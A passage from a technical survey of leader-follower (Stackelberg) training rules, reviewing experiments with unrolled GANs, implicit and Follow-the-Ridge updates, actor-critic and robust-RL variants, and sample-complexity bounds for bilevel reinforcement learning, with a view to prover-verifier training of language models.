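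The usual penalty for drifting from a reference model partly fixes this problem. In the example with two answers, suppose the reference model gives both equal probability and the penalty has weight β. The prover's best response becomes y = 1/(1 + e^(x/β)), which is unique and smooth. With β = 0.1, the verifier does best at x = 0.18, and the prover still writes the second answer 14% of the time. The penalty makes the best probabilities over texts unique, but many settings of the weights still produce them. A rule that differentiates the prover's probabilities could use the penalty's curvature directly, but one that inverts the Hessian over weights would still need damping or a pseudoinverse.

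The PL condition is no easier to justify. Saxena and Aggarwal note that this kind of regularity is hard to establish for constrained reinforcement learning with general policies, where the set of solutions may not even move at a bounded rate. Prover training also stops after a fixed number of steps. The prover-verifier game is general-sum, so a stable point need not be an equilibrium.

A reward model in the follower's role has the same flat directions in its weights. But a penalty on the squared size of the weights adds the same amount to every eigenvalue of H, so H is invertible wherever that amount is larger than any negative curvature. As in the game x(y − 1), the penalty can also change which solution training reaches.

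## Experiments on small games and image generators

With damping or a weight penalty, researchers can run these rules on networks that don't meet the assumptions of the proofs. Several groups did so between 2016 and 2022, mostly on GANs, with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower. Their papers usually claim both that the rule stops the two networks from circling and that it produces a better generator, but the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

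### Unrolled GANs

Metz and colleagues first trained a GAN on points drawn from eight clusters arranged in a circle. Under ordinary training, the generator put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved around the circle without settling. With ten unrolled discriminator steps, it soon covered all eight clusters. They also tested handwritten digits with a recurrent generator, which draws an image one column at a time and is hard to train in a GAN. Under ordinary training, this generator cycled through digit-like blobs, and 20 unrolled steps stopped the cycling.

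One experiment measured how much of the data a generator misses. Each image in the dataset had three random digits stacked in its colour channels, so there were 1,000 possible combinations. Each trained generator produced 25,600 images, a classifier read the digits, and the score was the number of combinations that appeared at least once. The table gives these counts, with standard errors, for discriminators a quarter and a half the size of the generator.

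| Unrolled steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-size discriminator | 31 ± 21 | 65 ± 35 | 236 ± 63 | 327 ± 75 |
| Half-size discriminator | 628 ± 141 | 524 ± 56 | 732 ± 45 | 817 ± 38 |

Ten unrolling steps helped in both cases, and helped the weaker discriminator far more. Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling in effect gives the discriminator more capacity. But they had shrunk the networks to make the failure appear, and networks of a more usual size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The table therefore shows that unrolling can help a GAN whose networks are too small, but a larger discriminator would have helped too.

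A single unrolled step was sometimes worse than none. In a test on coloured digits, Metz and colleagues measured how far the generator's colours were from the true distribution. With full-size networks, the distance was 0.034 without unrolling, 0.050 with one step and 0.025 with ten. They suspect that one step makes the networks oscillate. With the smallest networks, ten steps (0.075) did no better than none (0.073).

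Their most realistic test used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a standard convolutional GAN, with five runs at each setting. They saw no obvious difference in image quality between 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps, but unrolling made the images more varied. To measure variety, they searched for the generator input that best reproduced each training image. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 with no unrolling to 0.0181 with ten steps, with an uncertainty of about 0.002 on each figure. The ten-step generators gave the best reconstruction for 61% of the images, and those trained without unrolling did so for 0.6%.

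Metz and colleagues isolated the effect of the response term on the toy clusters by training the generator against the unrolled discriminator without the gradient through the discriminator's steps. The full method did better, but it also used more computation, since both versions took the same number of discriminator steps. A fair control would have given the plain version about twice as many steps, which is enough to match the unrolled gradient in the two-variable game.

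The work per generator update grows linearly with the number of unrolled steps, which Metz and colleagues call the method's main drawback. If the two networks are of similar size and differentiating through a discriminator step takes about as long as the step itself, ten unrolled steps add about twenty steps' worth of computation to a round that otherwise needs two, which makes training about eleven times slower.

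### Learning a covariance matrix

Fiez and colleagues tested the implicit rule first on a game with a known solution. The generator multiplies random noise by an m × m matrix V, so its outputs have covariance VVᵀ, and it has to match a target covariance Σ. The discriminator gives an output x the score xᵀWx, where W is another m × m matrix. The generator minimises

f(V, W) = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (Σ − VVᵀ)ᵢⱼ

and the discriminator maximises f minus η/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W, with η = m/5. At the equilibrium VVᵀ equals the target and W is zero.

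The experiment compared the implicit rule with simultaneous gradient descent by plotting the size of Σ − VVᵀ and of the symmetric part of W over training. The 2019 version used m = 3, 9 and 25, and both players started with a learning rate of 0.015. The 2020 version used learning rates of 0.015 for the leader and 0.03 for the follower. In both versions, simultaneous descent cycled, and the implicit rule reached the equilibrium in fewer iterations.

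The case m = 1 with a target of 1 shows why. Near the equilibrium, simultaneous descent at the 2020 rates has eigenvalues −0.2 ± 2.82i per unit of the leader's learning rate. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 148 steps and halve their distance to it every 330. The implicit rule has eigenvalues −0.82 and −19.6, so the players approach without circling and halve the distance every 56 steps.

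The baseline's learning rates explain much of that gap. The penalty gives the follower's loss a curvature of η = 0.2 in W, so a follower rate of 1/0.2 = 5 takes the follower to its best response in one step. If the leader's rate is 0.0125, simultaneous descent then nearly halves the distance to the equilibrium at every step. For larger m, the penalty still gives the same curvature in every direction, so the learning rates can still be chosen this way. The experiment shows that the implicit rule removes circling at rates where the plain rule circles. Both rules have the same equilibrium, so the experiment can't show that the implicit rule produces a better final model.

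### The implicit rule on GANs

For their neural-network tests, Fiez and colleagues used a generator with two hidden layers of 32 units and a discriminator with one such layer and only 129 parameters. They trained the networks on clusters of points in the plane, using the Adam optimiser, batches of 256 and a damping of 1 in the inverse Hessian.

When Fiez and colleagues trained GANs on four clusters arranged in a diamond, both the implicit rule and simultaneous descent learned the distribution well. This run used the original "saturating" loss, in which the generator minimises exactly what the discriminator maximises. For eight clusters in a circle, they used the common "non-saturating" loss, which gives the generator stronger gradients early on and makes the game general-sum. The implicit rule quickly came close to the true distribution, while simultaneous descent cycled and did badly for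 much of the run. They report that simultaneous descent settled once the learning rates had decayed enough.

The learning rates in the paper's appendix don't fit that explanation well. Both of the baseline's rates shrink by one part in ten million per step, or about 0.6% over 60,000 steps. Under the implicit rule, the leader's rate shrinks a hundred times faster and ends 45% lower. The two rules start from the same rates, but under the implicit rule the leader slows down relative to its follower, which is itself a known remedy for circling. A baseline with the same schedule would have separated the effect of the implicit rule from that of the slower leader.

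Fiez and colleagues then checked what kind of point each run had reached by computing the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the follower's Hessian H, the leader's own Hessian with the follower fixed, and S, the leader's curvature along the best response. Neither Hessian can have negative eigenvalues at a Nash equilibrium, while a Stackelberg equilibrium requires this only of H and S. In the diamond, both rules ended near points that met the Stackelberg condition but not the Nash condition. In the circle, simultaneous descent ended near a Nash equilibrium, and the implicit rule ended near a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not Nash.

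Those labels depend on the signs of very small numbers. If the generator matches the data exactly, the discriminator has nothing to detect and its output is flat. The generator's loss then has no curvature, so the leader's own eigenvalues should all be close to zero, as they were in the diamond. The formula for S also holds only in zero-sum games, so it does not apply to the circle. The checks do support the narrower conclusion that good generators occur at points that are not clearly Nash equilibria, and that ordinary training finds such points too.

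Their largest run trained a convolutional GAN with millions of parameters on MNIST digits. It produced realistic digits after 2,900 batches, which they offered as evidence that an update rule with an inverse Hessian is computationally feasible at that size. They approximated the inverse with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only Hessian-vector products.

That run used a damping of 5,000. In any direction where the follower's curvature is far below 5,000, the damped inverse is close to 1/5,000 = 0.0002. The response term then reduces to LOLA's with a look-ahead of 0.0002, which was also the initial learning rate of both networks. Unless the discriminator's loss was extremely sharply curved, the leader was anticipating roughly one small follower step. The run shows that such an update is computationally feasible and stable, but it provides little evidence about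 differentiating through a true best response.

### Follow-the-Ridge

Wang and colleagues first compared their rule, Follow-the-Ridge, with five others on three two-variable games. In −3x² − y² + 4xy, where the origin is an equilibrium, simultaneous descent and extragradient diverged. In 3x² + y² + 4xy, where the origin is not an equilibrium, every method except Follow-the-Ridge converged to it. In the third game, which was more complicated, the other methods entered limit cycles.

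All the methods used a learning rate of 0.05 for both players. Plain descent gets the first two games right if the follower's learning rate is more than three times the leader's and the steps are small. The comparison therefore shows only that Follow-the-Ridge doesn't need unequal learning rates, which is useful when nobody knows the right ratio in advance.

Wang and colleagues tested their method, Follow-the-Ridge, on a GAN. The data were 5,000 points from three narrow clusters on a line, and both networks had two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers tuned the learning rate for simultaneous descent and tried seven penalty strengths for consensus optimisation, a method that penalises large gradients. After 50,000 iterations, simultaneous descent and extragradient had missed clusters. Consensus optimisation found all three but was still converging. Follow-the-Ridge found all three, and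 by then its gradients had almost vanished and the discriminator's output was flat. It also recovered the missing clusters when started from the networks trained by simultaneous descent.

A direct test for circling measured the angle between the update and the straight line from the starting parameters to the final ones, at points along that line. Strong rotation produces a bump in the angle near the end point, but the test showed only the change of sign that ordinary convergence produces. The eigenvalues of H and S also had the signs that a local Stackelberg equilibrium requires.

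The evidence for a better final model is weaker. On data from nine clusters in the plane, simultaneous descent also covered every cluster, although its gradients never vanished. Wang and colleagues concluded that sample quality is a poor measure of convergence. They then trained larger networks on MNIST zeros and ones for 100,000 iterations. The gradients fell much faster under Follow-the-Ridge, though not to zero, and the images did not show the difference well.

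The rule they ran on networks also differs from the one in their theorem. To keep the linear system solvable, they multiplied both sides by H, which squares the ratio between the steepest and flattest curvatures, and then ran only five or ten conjugate-gradient iterations. With many different curvatures, so few iterations recover the steep directions well and the flat ones poorly. They also adjusted the damping during training and dropped the correction whenever a local quadratic model predicted its effect badly enough, leaving the follower with an ordinary gradient step.

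Speed also depended on standard optimiser techniques. With each parameter's step rescaled, as in the RMSprop optimiser, training on the three clusters converged within 50,000 iterations, whereas the plain rule took up to 500,000. Momentum of 0.9 cut this to under 10,000. Wang and colleagues tuned plain descent most thoroughly on a four-variable quadratic game, searching 225 combinations of learning rate, speed ratio and momentum. There, momentum greatly sped up Follow-the-Ridge but barely helped plain descent, as the theory predicts for real and complex eigenvalues respectively.

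### HessianFR

*HessianFR* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added a third part to the follower's update, a Newton step −H⁻¹ ∂L₂/∂φ, which moves the follower the same fraction of the distance to its best response whether the loss is steep or flat. Follow-the-Ridge already solves a linear system with H for its correction, and the Newton step can share that solve, so Gao and colleagues estimate that it adds almost no work per update. The time saved comes from needing fewer updates.

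The theory predicts that adding a Newton step to the follower's update greatly reduces the number of steps needed when the follower's curvatures differ widely. Suppose S = 1 and the follower has curvatures 1 and 0.01. Near the equilibrium, Follow-the-Ridge needs about 690 steps to cut the distance a thousandfold, because it converges slowly in the flat direction. With equal weight on the gradient step and the Newton step, the follower's effective curvatures become 2 and 1.01, and about 10 steps are enough. This assumes an exact inverse of the follower's Hessian. A damping of 0.1 would leave only 9% of the Newton step in the flat direction and remove most of the advantage.

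Gao and colleagues report that HessianFR converged in fewer iterations and fewer seconds than the other algorithms on synthetic data, and produced better images than the baselines on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a large set of celebrity faces. The image results are the most direct claim of a better final model among these experiments. They support the Newton step as much as anticipation, since the Newton step brings the follower closer to its best response whether or not the leader has moved. Gao and colleagues also compared HessianFR with a pure Newton follower, which has the same local rate in theory but needs careful pretraining that is hard to achieve in practice.

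### Simpler stabilisers

Gao and colleagues write that most earlier work stabilised GANs through regularisation and model design. Their main example is the Wasserstein GAN, which limits how quickly the discriminator's output can change and, by their account, greatly improved image quality and stability. They name a faster follower and several follower steps per leader step as the two most popular variants of gradient descent for GANs, neither of which uses a response term. In later experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA that penalised the discriminator's gradient, changing only the speed ratio between the players had a marked effect on performance.

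The new rules often needed the simpler stabilisers too. For their MNIST run, Wang and colleagues used spectral normalisation, which bounds the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weight matrices, and added a weight penalty to make H invertible. *A Survey on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes unrolling as a solution to mode collapse, but the unrolled models covered only 327 and 817 of 1,000 modes. By 2022 some researchers had moved away from adversarial training. Gao and colleagues point to score-based models, which learn the slope of the data's log-density with a single network and are easier to optimise.

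The response term may still be useful in GANs, since researchers may have avoided it because it takes more computation or is harder to program. But its demonstrated benefit was mainly to stop the players from circling, and methods that need less computation also did that.

### From small followers to large ones

The neural-network followers in these experiments ranged from 129 parameters to a few million, and those in the two-variable and covariance games were smaller still. The discriminator in Wang and colleagues' MNIST run had about 665,000 parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter prover that Kim and Lee trained is roughly 10,000 times larger. Some of the evidence should still apply at that scale. A rule that keeps the players from circling in small games should also do so in larger ones wherever it gets a good estimate of the follower's response. Researchers can compute enough of the curvature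 to check whether a resting point is an equilibrium only in small experiments. A rule that fails on 129 parameters despite careful tuning is unlikely to do better on billions.

Success with a small follower transfers less well to larger ones, because the approximations get worse with size. Five conjugate-gradient iterations may be enough for a follower whose loss has a few steep directions but too few for one with thousands of nearly flat directions. Damping strong enough to keep training stable can reduce the rule to a one-step look-ahead, as it probably did in the largest run by Fiez and colleagues. Stable training would then be weak evidence that the leader's updates had accounted for a trained follower's response.

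These experiments also never tested whether the response term changes where training ends, and that possible change is the main reason to use the term in a general-sum game. With the saturating loss, the game is zero-sum and the response term vanishes at the follower's best response. The non-saturating loss makes the game general-sum, but if the discriminator is flexible enough, a generator that matches the data is a resting point with or without the response term. The covariance game also has the same equilibrium with or without it. When a verifier leads a prover, the resting point isn't guaranteed to stay the same, and the response term could shift it, as it did in the game where the leader minimises f + y.

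In all of these GANs, the follower is a classifier with a differentiable loss, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for a reward model that developers retrain on new outputs. A prover resembles the generator, which was always the leader in these experiments. Metz and colleagues suggested unrolling the generator's updates when training the discriminator, but left this as future work. The generator would then be the follower, but it would still have a differentiable loss, which a prover lacks.

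## Followers trained by reinforcement learning

Software cannot exactly differentiate the loss of a follower trained by reinforcement learning, such as a prover. The formula for the response term still holds, but each part of it is an average that the leader's update must estimate from sampled answers and their rewards.

### The response term from sampled answers

Suppose the follower writes answer *a* with probability π_φ(a) and earns the reward r_θ(a), which depends on the leader's parameters, as a prover's reward depends on its verifier. The follower also pays a penalty of weight β for drifting from a reference model π_ref. The penalty is the average of log(π_φ(a)/π_ref(a)) over its answers, known as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The leader's loss is the average of some ℓ_θ(a). Let s(a) be the gradient of log π_φ(a) in φ, which a policy gradient multiplies by the reward. The pieces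 of the response term −CᵀH⁻¹ ∂L₁/∂φ are then

∂L₁/∂φ = E[ℓ_θ(a) s(a)]

C = −E[s(a) ∂r_θ(a)/∂θ]

H = −E[R(a) (s(a)s(a)ᵀ + ∂s(a)/∂φ)] + β E[s(a)s(a)ᵀ]

where E is the average over the follower's answers and R(a) = r_θ(a) − β log(π_φ(a)/π_ref(a)) is the reward net of the penalty.

The first two pieces contain s(a) once, like any policy gradient, but H contains its square, which is much noisier. For example, an answer might have 100 tokens, each one of two equally likely options, with a single parameter that shifts the odds for all of them. Over sampled answers, the standard deviation of s(a) is 5, and that of the bracket in H is about 35. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the true first and second derivatives of expected reward are both zero. Estimating them with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,500 answers for the first and 124,000 for the second. With 400 tokens, it takes 10,000 and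 2 million. The standard remedy of subtracting the average reward removes the noise in this example, but when rewards vary between answers, the noise still grows with length in the same way.

Inverting a noisy estimate of H adds a bias. If the true curvature is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the inverse averages 1.33 instead of 1. Adding a damping of 1 before inverting lowers the average to 0.53. That is close to 0.5, the damped inverse of the true curvature, but the computed response is then only about half of the real one.

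Zheng, Fiez and colleagues estimate the term in this way, with damping, in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021). In a later version (2021), they describe multiplying separately estimated averages as a heuristic and leave open how the batch size affects the estimate of H.

Unrolling also works with samples. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues simulate several of the follower's policy-gradient steps and differentiate through them with DiCE, an estimator whose repeated derivatives are correct on average. They also found that LOLA, which predicts one plain gradient step by the other player, is sensitive to how the weights encode the policy, because a gradient step depends on that encoding. When they gave LOLA two networks with the same behaviour but different weights in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the updated policies differed widely.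 LOLA also stopped learning tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, when they changed only the coordinates of the policy's parameters. Their method, POLA, instead predicts a follower that is penalised for changing its behaviour. In its ideal form, POLA's result doesn't depend on how the weights encode the policy.

### A follower held near a reference model

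Without a penalty, the follower's best response can jump when the rewards change slightly, as in the earlier game with two answers. The KL penalty makes the response smooth and gives it a simple formula.

Suppose the follower can spread its probability over answers in any way it likes. At its optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so R(a) has the same value for every answer. Solving for the probabilities gives

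π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r_θ(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. This is called a Boltzmann policy. Taking the logarithm and differentiating in θ gives

∂log π*(a)/∂θ = (∂r_θ(a)/∂θ − E[∂r_θ/∂θ]) / β

The subtracted average is the derivative of β log Z. The average of any quantity g(a) that doesn't itself contain θ therefore changes at the rate

∂E[g]/∂θ = E[g(a) ∂log π*(a)/∂θ] = Cov(g, ∂r_θ/∂θ) / β

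The covariance measures whether answers with a high g are also those whose reward rises fastest as θ increases. Putting the leader's loss in place of g and adding its partial gradient gives

total gradient = E[∂ℓ_θ/∂θ] + Cov(ℓ_θ, ∂r_θ/∂θ) / β

Suppose the follower chooses between two answers, each with probability 0.5, and β = 0.5. Let θ be the reward of the first answer, and let g be 1 for that answer and 0 for the other. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of the first answer changes by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 per unit of reward. Lowering its reward by 0.1 should lower its probability by 0.05, to 0.45. The exact value is 1/(1 + e^0.2) = 0.4502. If the leader loses 1 whenever the follower writes the first answer, the response term is 0.5 and the partial gradient is zero.

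The general formula gives the same result. R(a) is constant at the optimum and the bracketed term in H always averages to zero, so the noisy part of H disappears, leaving β E[s(a)s(a)ᵀ]. In the example, H is 0.125, C is −0.25 and ∂L₁/∂φ is 0.25, so the response term is 0.25 × 0.25/0.125 = 0.5.

The covariance formula uses only sampled answers, the leader's loss on each, and the gradient of each answer's reward with respect to the leader's parameters. It doesn't involve the follower's weights, so it doesn't matter that many settings of the weights produce the same policy. However, dividing by β amplifies sampling noise. For a given error in the covariance, halving β doubles the error in the gradient, so reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many answers.

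Other leader updates also don't depend on how the follower trains. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) presents HPGD, which works with any algorithm that brings the follower close to its optimum, even when the leader can only observe what the follower does. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) uses the equation that a regularised optimal policy satisfies to derive a leader gradient that needs no second derivatives.

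In a task with many steps, an action also affects later rewards. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) therefore replaces the reward's gradient with the discounted sum of reward gradients that follow an action, minus the average of that sum from the same state. It trains networks to predict both quantities, much as reinforcement-learning algorithms predict future reward. If the leader has a million parameters, each prediction is a list of a million numbers, so removing the Hessian does not by itself keep the computation small. When the reward comes only at the end of a text, the whole text can count as one action, and these predictions are unnecessary.

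### When a real policy departs from the formula

The formula gives a slope, so it is accurate only for changes in reward that are small compared with β. With β = 0.01 in the two-answer example, it predicts that lowering the first answer's reward by 0.1 will lower its probability by 2.5, which is impossible. The true probability falls to about 0.00005. Similarly, answers that the follower almost never writes contribute almost nothing to the covariance, although a large change in the leader could make one of them the most likely answer.

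A neural network may also be unable to adjust each answer separately. Suppose a follower must use the same probability for "yes" on two questions, and the leader lowers the reward for "yes" by 0.1 on one and raises it by 0.1 on the other. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, but the follower stays at 0.5 on both. Saxena and colleagues handle this by assuming two bounds on how much the best policy the network can represent differs from the corresponding Boltzmann policy, one for the log-probabilities and one for how they change with the leader's parameters. The error in the leader's gradient is at most proportional to the two bounds, and it is zero if the network can represent every Boltzmann policy.

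A follower that stops training early has moved only part of the way to its best response. In the two-answer example, let the follower's parameter be the log-odds of the first answer, with a learning rate of 1. Each exact gradient step closes about an eighth of the remaining gap. After five steps, the first answer's probability has fallen to about 0.476 instead of 0.45, so the formula overstates the response by a factor of two. Assuming the follower's loss satisfies the PL condition, Saxena and colleagues prove that the squared distance from the optimal parameters shrinks exponentially with the number of follower steps, down to a floor set by the batch size, the length of the sampled episodes and errors in the estimated values.

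At the optimum, R(a) is the same for every answer, so researchers can test whether the follower has reached the optimum by computing R(a) for a sample of its answers and measuring how much the values vary. The test needs only rewards and log-probabilities, which a developer who controls both models already has. A wide spread means that the follower has not reached the policy the formula describes, but a narrow spread is less conclusive because the sample might miss rare answers with high rewards.

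### How many samples the proofs require

The earlier convergence results, for ordinary losses, give the number of steps needed to make the leader's gradient smaller than ε. Papers on bilevel reinforcement learning usually give the number of samples of the follower's behaviour needed to bring the average squared gradient down to order ε, so in those papers a gradient of size 0.01 corresponds to ε = 0.0001.

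Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first sample complexity bound for bilevel reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions, about ε⁻³ samples. They use the penalty method already described for ordinary losses, with a penalty weight of 1/σ. Earlier penalty methods, such as the one in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024), had convergence proofs but no comparable sample bound.

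As with ordinary losses, a larger weight makes the gradient more accurate but multiplies the sampling noise, so the batch must grow to about ε⁻² samples. The leader takes about ε⁻¹ steps, which brings the total to about ε⁻³ samples.

Saxena and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula, which has no σ, so a batch of about ε⁻¹ samples is enough. This reduces the total to about ε⁻² samples without computing any Hessians.

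| Work | States and actions | Source of the response term | Samples | At a gradient of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | finite | equation for the optimal policy | ε^(−3.5) | 10¹⁴ |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | continuous | penalty method | ε⁻³ | 10¹² |
| Saxena and colleagues | continuous | Boltzmann formula | ε⁻² | 10⁸ |

The counts omit constants and logarithms. After adjusting for the different meaning of ε, the second-to-last count matches the best dependence on accuracy for ordinary losses with noisy gradients when Hessian products are not used, and the last count matches the best when they are.

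Saxena and colleagues' bound requires strong assumptions. Besides the PL condition, the follower's Hessian must be invertible at the optimum that training selects, which excludes language models whose weights can change without changing the output. More samples also don't remove the error floor that arises if the network can't represent the Boltzmann policy or the value estimates are wrong.

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, show that the PL assumption can fail. They construct a smooth policy that gives every action a positive probability, and whose values the critic can represent exactly, yet training can stop at a suboptimal point, which the PL condition rules out. They instead derive curvature near the reference policy from a sufficiently strong KL penalty and conditions on the network's starting point.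 Their bound is also about ε⁻² samples, including those used to train the value estimates.

The method compares two nearby policies and divides the difference by a small number *c*, which would normally amplify the noise as *c* shrinks. Evaluating both policies on the same trajectories, suitably weighted, cancels most of that noise. All the models update together, with no inner loop that retrains the follower. The proof covers only purpose-built policy networks with a fixed number of trainable coordinates, and only a local best response near the reference policy, so it gives little assurance about an ordinary language model.

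Saxena and Aggarwal's method, which differentiates the probability of the follower's whole training record, needs none of these conditions. Its sample count is ε⁻²δ⁻⁶, where ε is the leader's error and δ is the follower's accuracy. Most of the earlier figure of 10¹⁶ therefore comes from requiring a precise follower, and relaxing δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces it to 10¹⁰.

### Actor and critic as leader and follower

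Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow each of the actor's actions. Zheng and colleagues treat the two as players in a Stackelberg game. When the actor leads, the critic is the follower, and its squared prediction error is much easier to differentiate than an expected reward.

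In a small example, the actor chooses a number θ and earns −θ²/5, and the critic estimates this reward as *w*θ. The critic that fits the current θ has *w* = −θ/5. The actor's partial gradient is therefore −θ/5, half the true slope of −2θ/5. The response term adds the other half by accounting for how *w* changes with θ. *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (2021) proves more generally that, under stated conditions, the actor's total gradient is the true policy gradient. The response term corrects for a critic that is accurate only at the actor's current choice. A critic that was also accurate for nearby actions would give the right slope without it.

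In simulations of this example, ordinary training circled for a long time before settling, and using the total gradient removed the circling. However, the critic's curvature is 2θ², which is zero at the resting point θ = 0. A damped version of the total-gradient rule converged faster than the undamped one.

Zheng and colleagues then compared three standard algorithms with their leader-follower versions on simulated control tasks, keeping the networks and settings the same:

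| Algorithm | Result with the actor as leader |
|---|---|
| Plain actor-critic | Better, and best of all with many critic steps per actor step |
| DDPG, which learns from stored experience | Better by a clear margin on all four tasks |
| Soft actor-critic, which also rewards random behaviour | Little or no visible advantage |

On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the leader-follower version of actor-critic with one critic step per actor step beat plain actor-critic with 80 critic steps per actor step. Extra training of the follower, here the critic, therefore did not make up for leaving out the response term on this task, although in the earlier zero-sum example twenty plain steps matched ten unrolled ones.

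The gains shrank as the base algorithm improved. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the plotted returns reach about 150 for plain actor-critic and its leader-follower version, and about 3,000 for soft actor-critic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that soft actor-critic's reward for randomness already makes the game better behaved. In their small example, adding such a reward also made the ordinary and total gradients behave alike.

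They also reversed the roles in the two algorithms that learn from stored experience, making the policy the follower. The leading critic still beat standard DDPG on every task except Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, but did worse than the leading actor on every task. They attribute this to the critic's squared error, which makes its best response easier to compute. This is modest evidence that a policy is harder to use as the follower than a regression model.

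A later method, SCORER, keeps the order of play but drops the response term. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning*, Martinez, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the value network the leader and the network that encodes observations the follower. They judge that the response term takes too much computation and give the follower a higher learning rate instead. They report consistent gains over standard value-based agents. Because the two networks minimise different losses, a faster follower does not guarantee that the leader reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium. The reported gains also don't measure what the response term would have added.

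### A protagonist that leads its adversary

Robust reinforcement learning is closer to the prover-verifier game, because both players are policies that learn from sampled rewards. The protagonist is the agent that developers want to deploy, and an adversary changes its environment during training to expose weaknesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the protagonist the leader, since developers fix its policy before deploying it in an uncertain environment.

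They also changed the adversary's reward. A purely hostile adversary can learn to make the task impossible, which teaches the protagonist nothing. Theirs maximises

α × (minus the protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (the best return possible in that environment)

An extra agent, trained in the adversary's current environment, estimates the second part. The game is zero-sum when α = 1, and when α = 0.5 the adversary looks for environments where the protagonist falls furthest short of the best possible performance.

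The protagonist's update estimates the response term from sampled episodes and adds damping to the adversary's Hessian before inverting it. The adversary takes one policy-gradient step per round, so it is never trained to a full best response.

In a simulated highway merge, the adversary set how aggressively another car drove. Against a zero-sum adversary, the protagonist's reward collapsed after about 20 iterations because the other car learned to block the lane. With α = 0.5 and the leader's total gradient, the protagonist learned to change lanes and avoid the other car. It also earned much more reward than the baselines when Huang and colleagues varied the other car's aggressiveness from 0 to 10. In a lunar-landing game where the adversary delayed the protagonist's controls, this method did best at delays of zero to three steps.

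Those comparisons change both the adversary's reward and the learning rule, and changing α alone had a large effect. In the landing game, agents trained with α at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, those at 0 were fragile, and those at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious. Only one experiment isolates the response term. With α fixed at 0.5, Huang and colleagues compared their rule with equal alternating updates and with three adversary steps per protagonist step. Their rule trained more steadily and varied much less between runs. Each curve averages five runs, and both players were small networks.

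The adversaries in these tasks chose only one number at each step. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) uses the same damped gradient for one of two competing agents and estimates the parts of that gradient from stored experience. In both cases, the response term depends on second derivatives of a policy's objective, which are far harder to estimate when the policy generates hundreds of tokens.

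### Perturbing the leader and waiting for the reply

The leader can also learn how the follower responds by trying something and watching. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, do this with an algorithm called Hi-C, partly because Hessians estimated from sampled episodes have high variance. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's reward or how it learns. Each update has four steps:

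1. Add or subtract a small amount δ to each of the leader's parameters, choosing the signs at random.
2. Keep these altered parameters fixed for *k* rounds while the follower adapts.
3. Measure the leader's payoff against the adapted follower.
4. Divide the payoff by each parameter's own change, +δ or −δ, and move the parameter by the result times the learning rate.

The payoff already includes the follower's reply, so the average estimate is the total gradient, apart from errors that vanish as δ shrinks and the follower approaches its best response.

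Loftin and colleagues tested Hi-C on a two-firm Cournot model. Each firm chooses an output, *x* for the leader and *y* for the follower, and earns its output times 49 − *x* − *y*. If both choose at once, each produces 16.3 and earns 267. A leader that anticipates the follower's best response, *y* = (49 − *x*)/2, produces 24.5 and earns 300, while the follower earns 150. In 32 runs against a follower that used plain gradient ascent, Hi-C converged to the leader's solution.

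The same game shows how noisy the estimate is. At *x* = 16 the leader earns 264 after the follower's reply, and the true slope of its payoff is 8.5. With δ = 0.1, the payoff is 264.845 if the leader raises its output and 263.145 if it lowers it. Dividing these by +0.1 and −0.1 gives 2,648 and −2,631, which average 8.5 but are each far from it. Subtracting 264 from each payoff before dividing gives 8.45 and 8.55. Loftin and colleagues suggest a baseline of this kind as an option.

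A baseline doesn't remove the noise from changing many parameters at once. If a leader has a million parameters with equal slopes, the effect of any one is about a thousand times smaller than the combined effect of the rest. Averaging out this noise would take on the order of a million trials, each including a full period of follower training. Hi-C therefore suits a leader with few parameters, such as the weights of a reward with several components, far better than it suits a neural network.

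Loftin and colleagues prove that the leader converges to points where its total gradient is zero if the best response is unique and smooth and the follower's error shrinks faster than δ. If the follower's reward curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, *k* only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of updates. Where the reward is nearly flat, the follower can look settled while still drifting, in which case the leader would measure the wrong payoff.

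But the experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The learning rates must have an infinite sum, and the squares of the ratio of learning rate to δ must have a finite sum. In the experiment, δ shrank as *n*^(−0.6), where *n* counts the updates, and no learning rate that falls as a power of *n* can then meet both conditions. The runs are still evidence that Hi-C can work in a small game.

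### Learning a model of the reply

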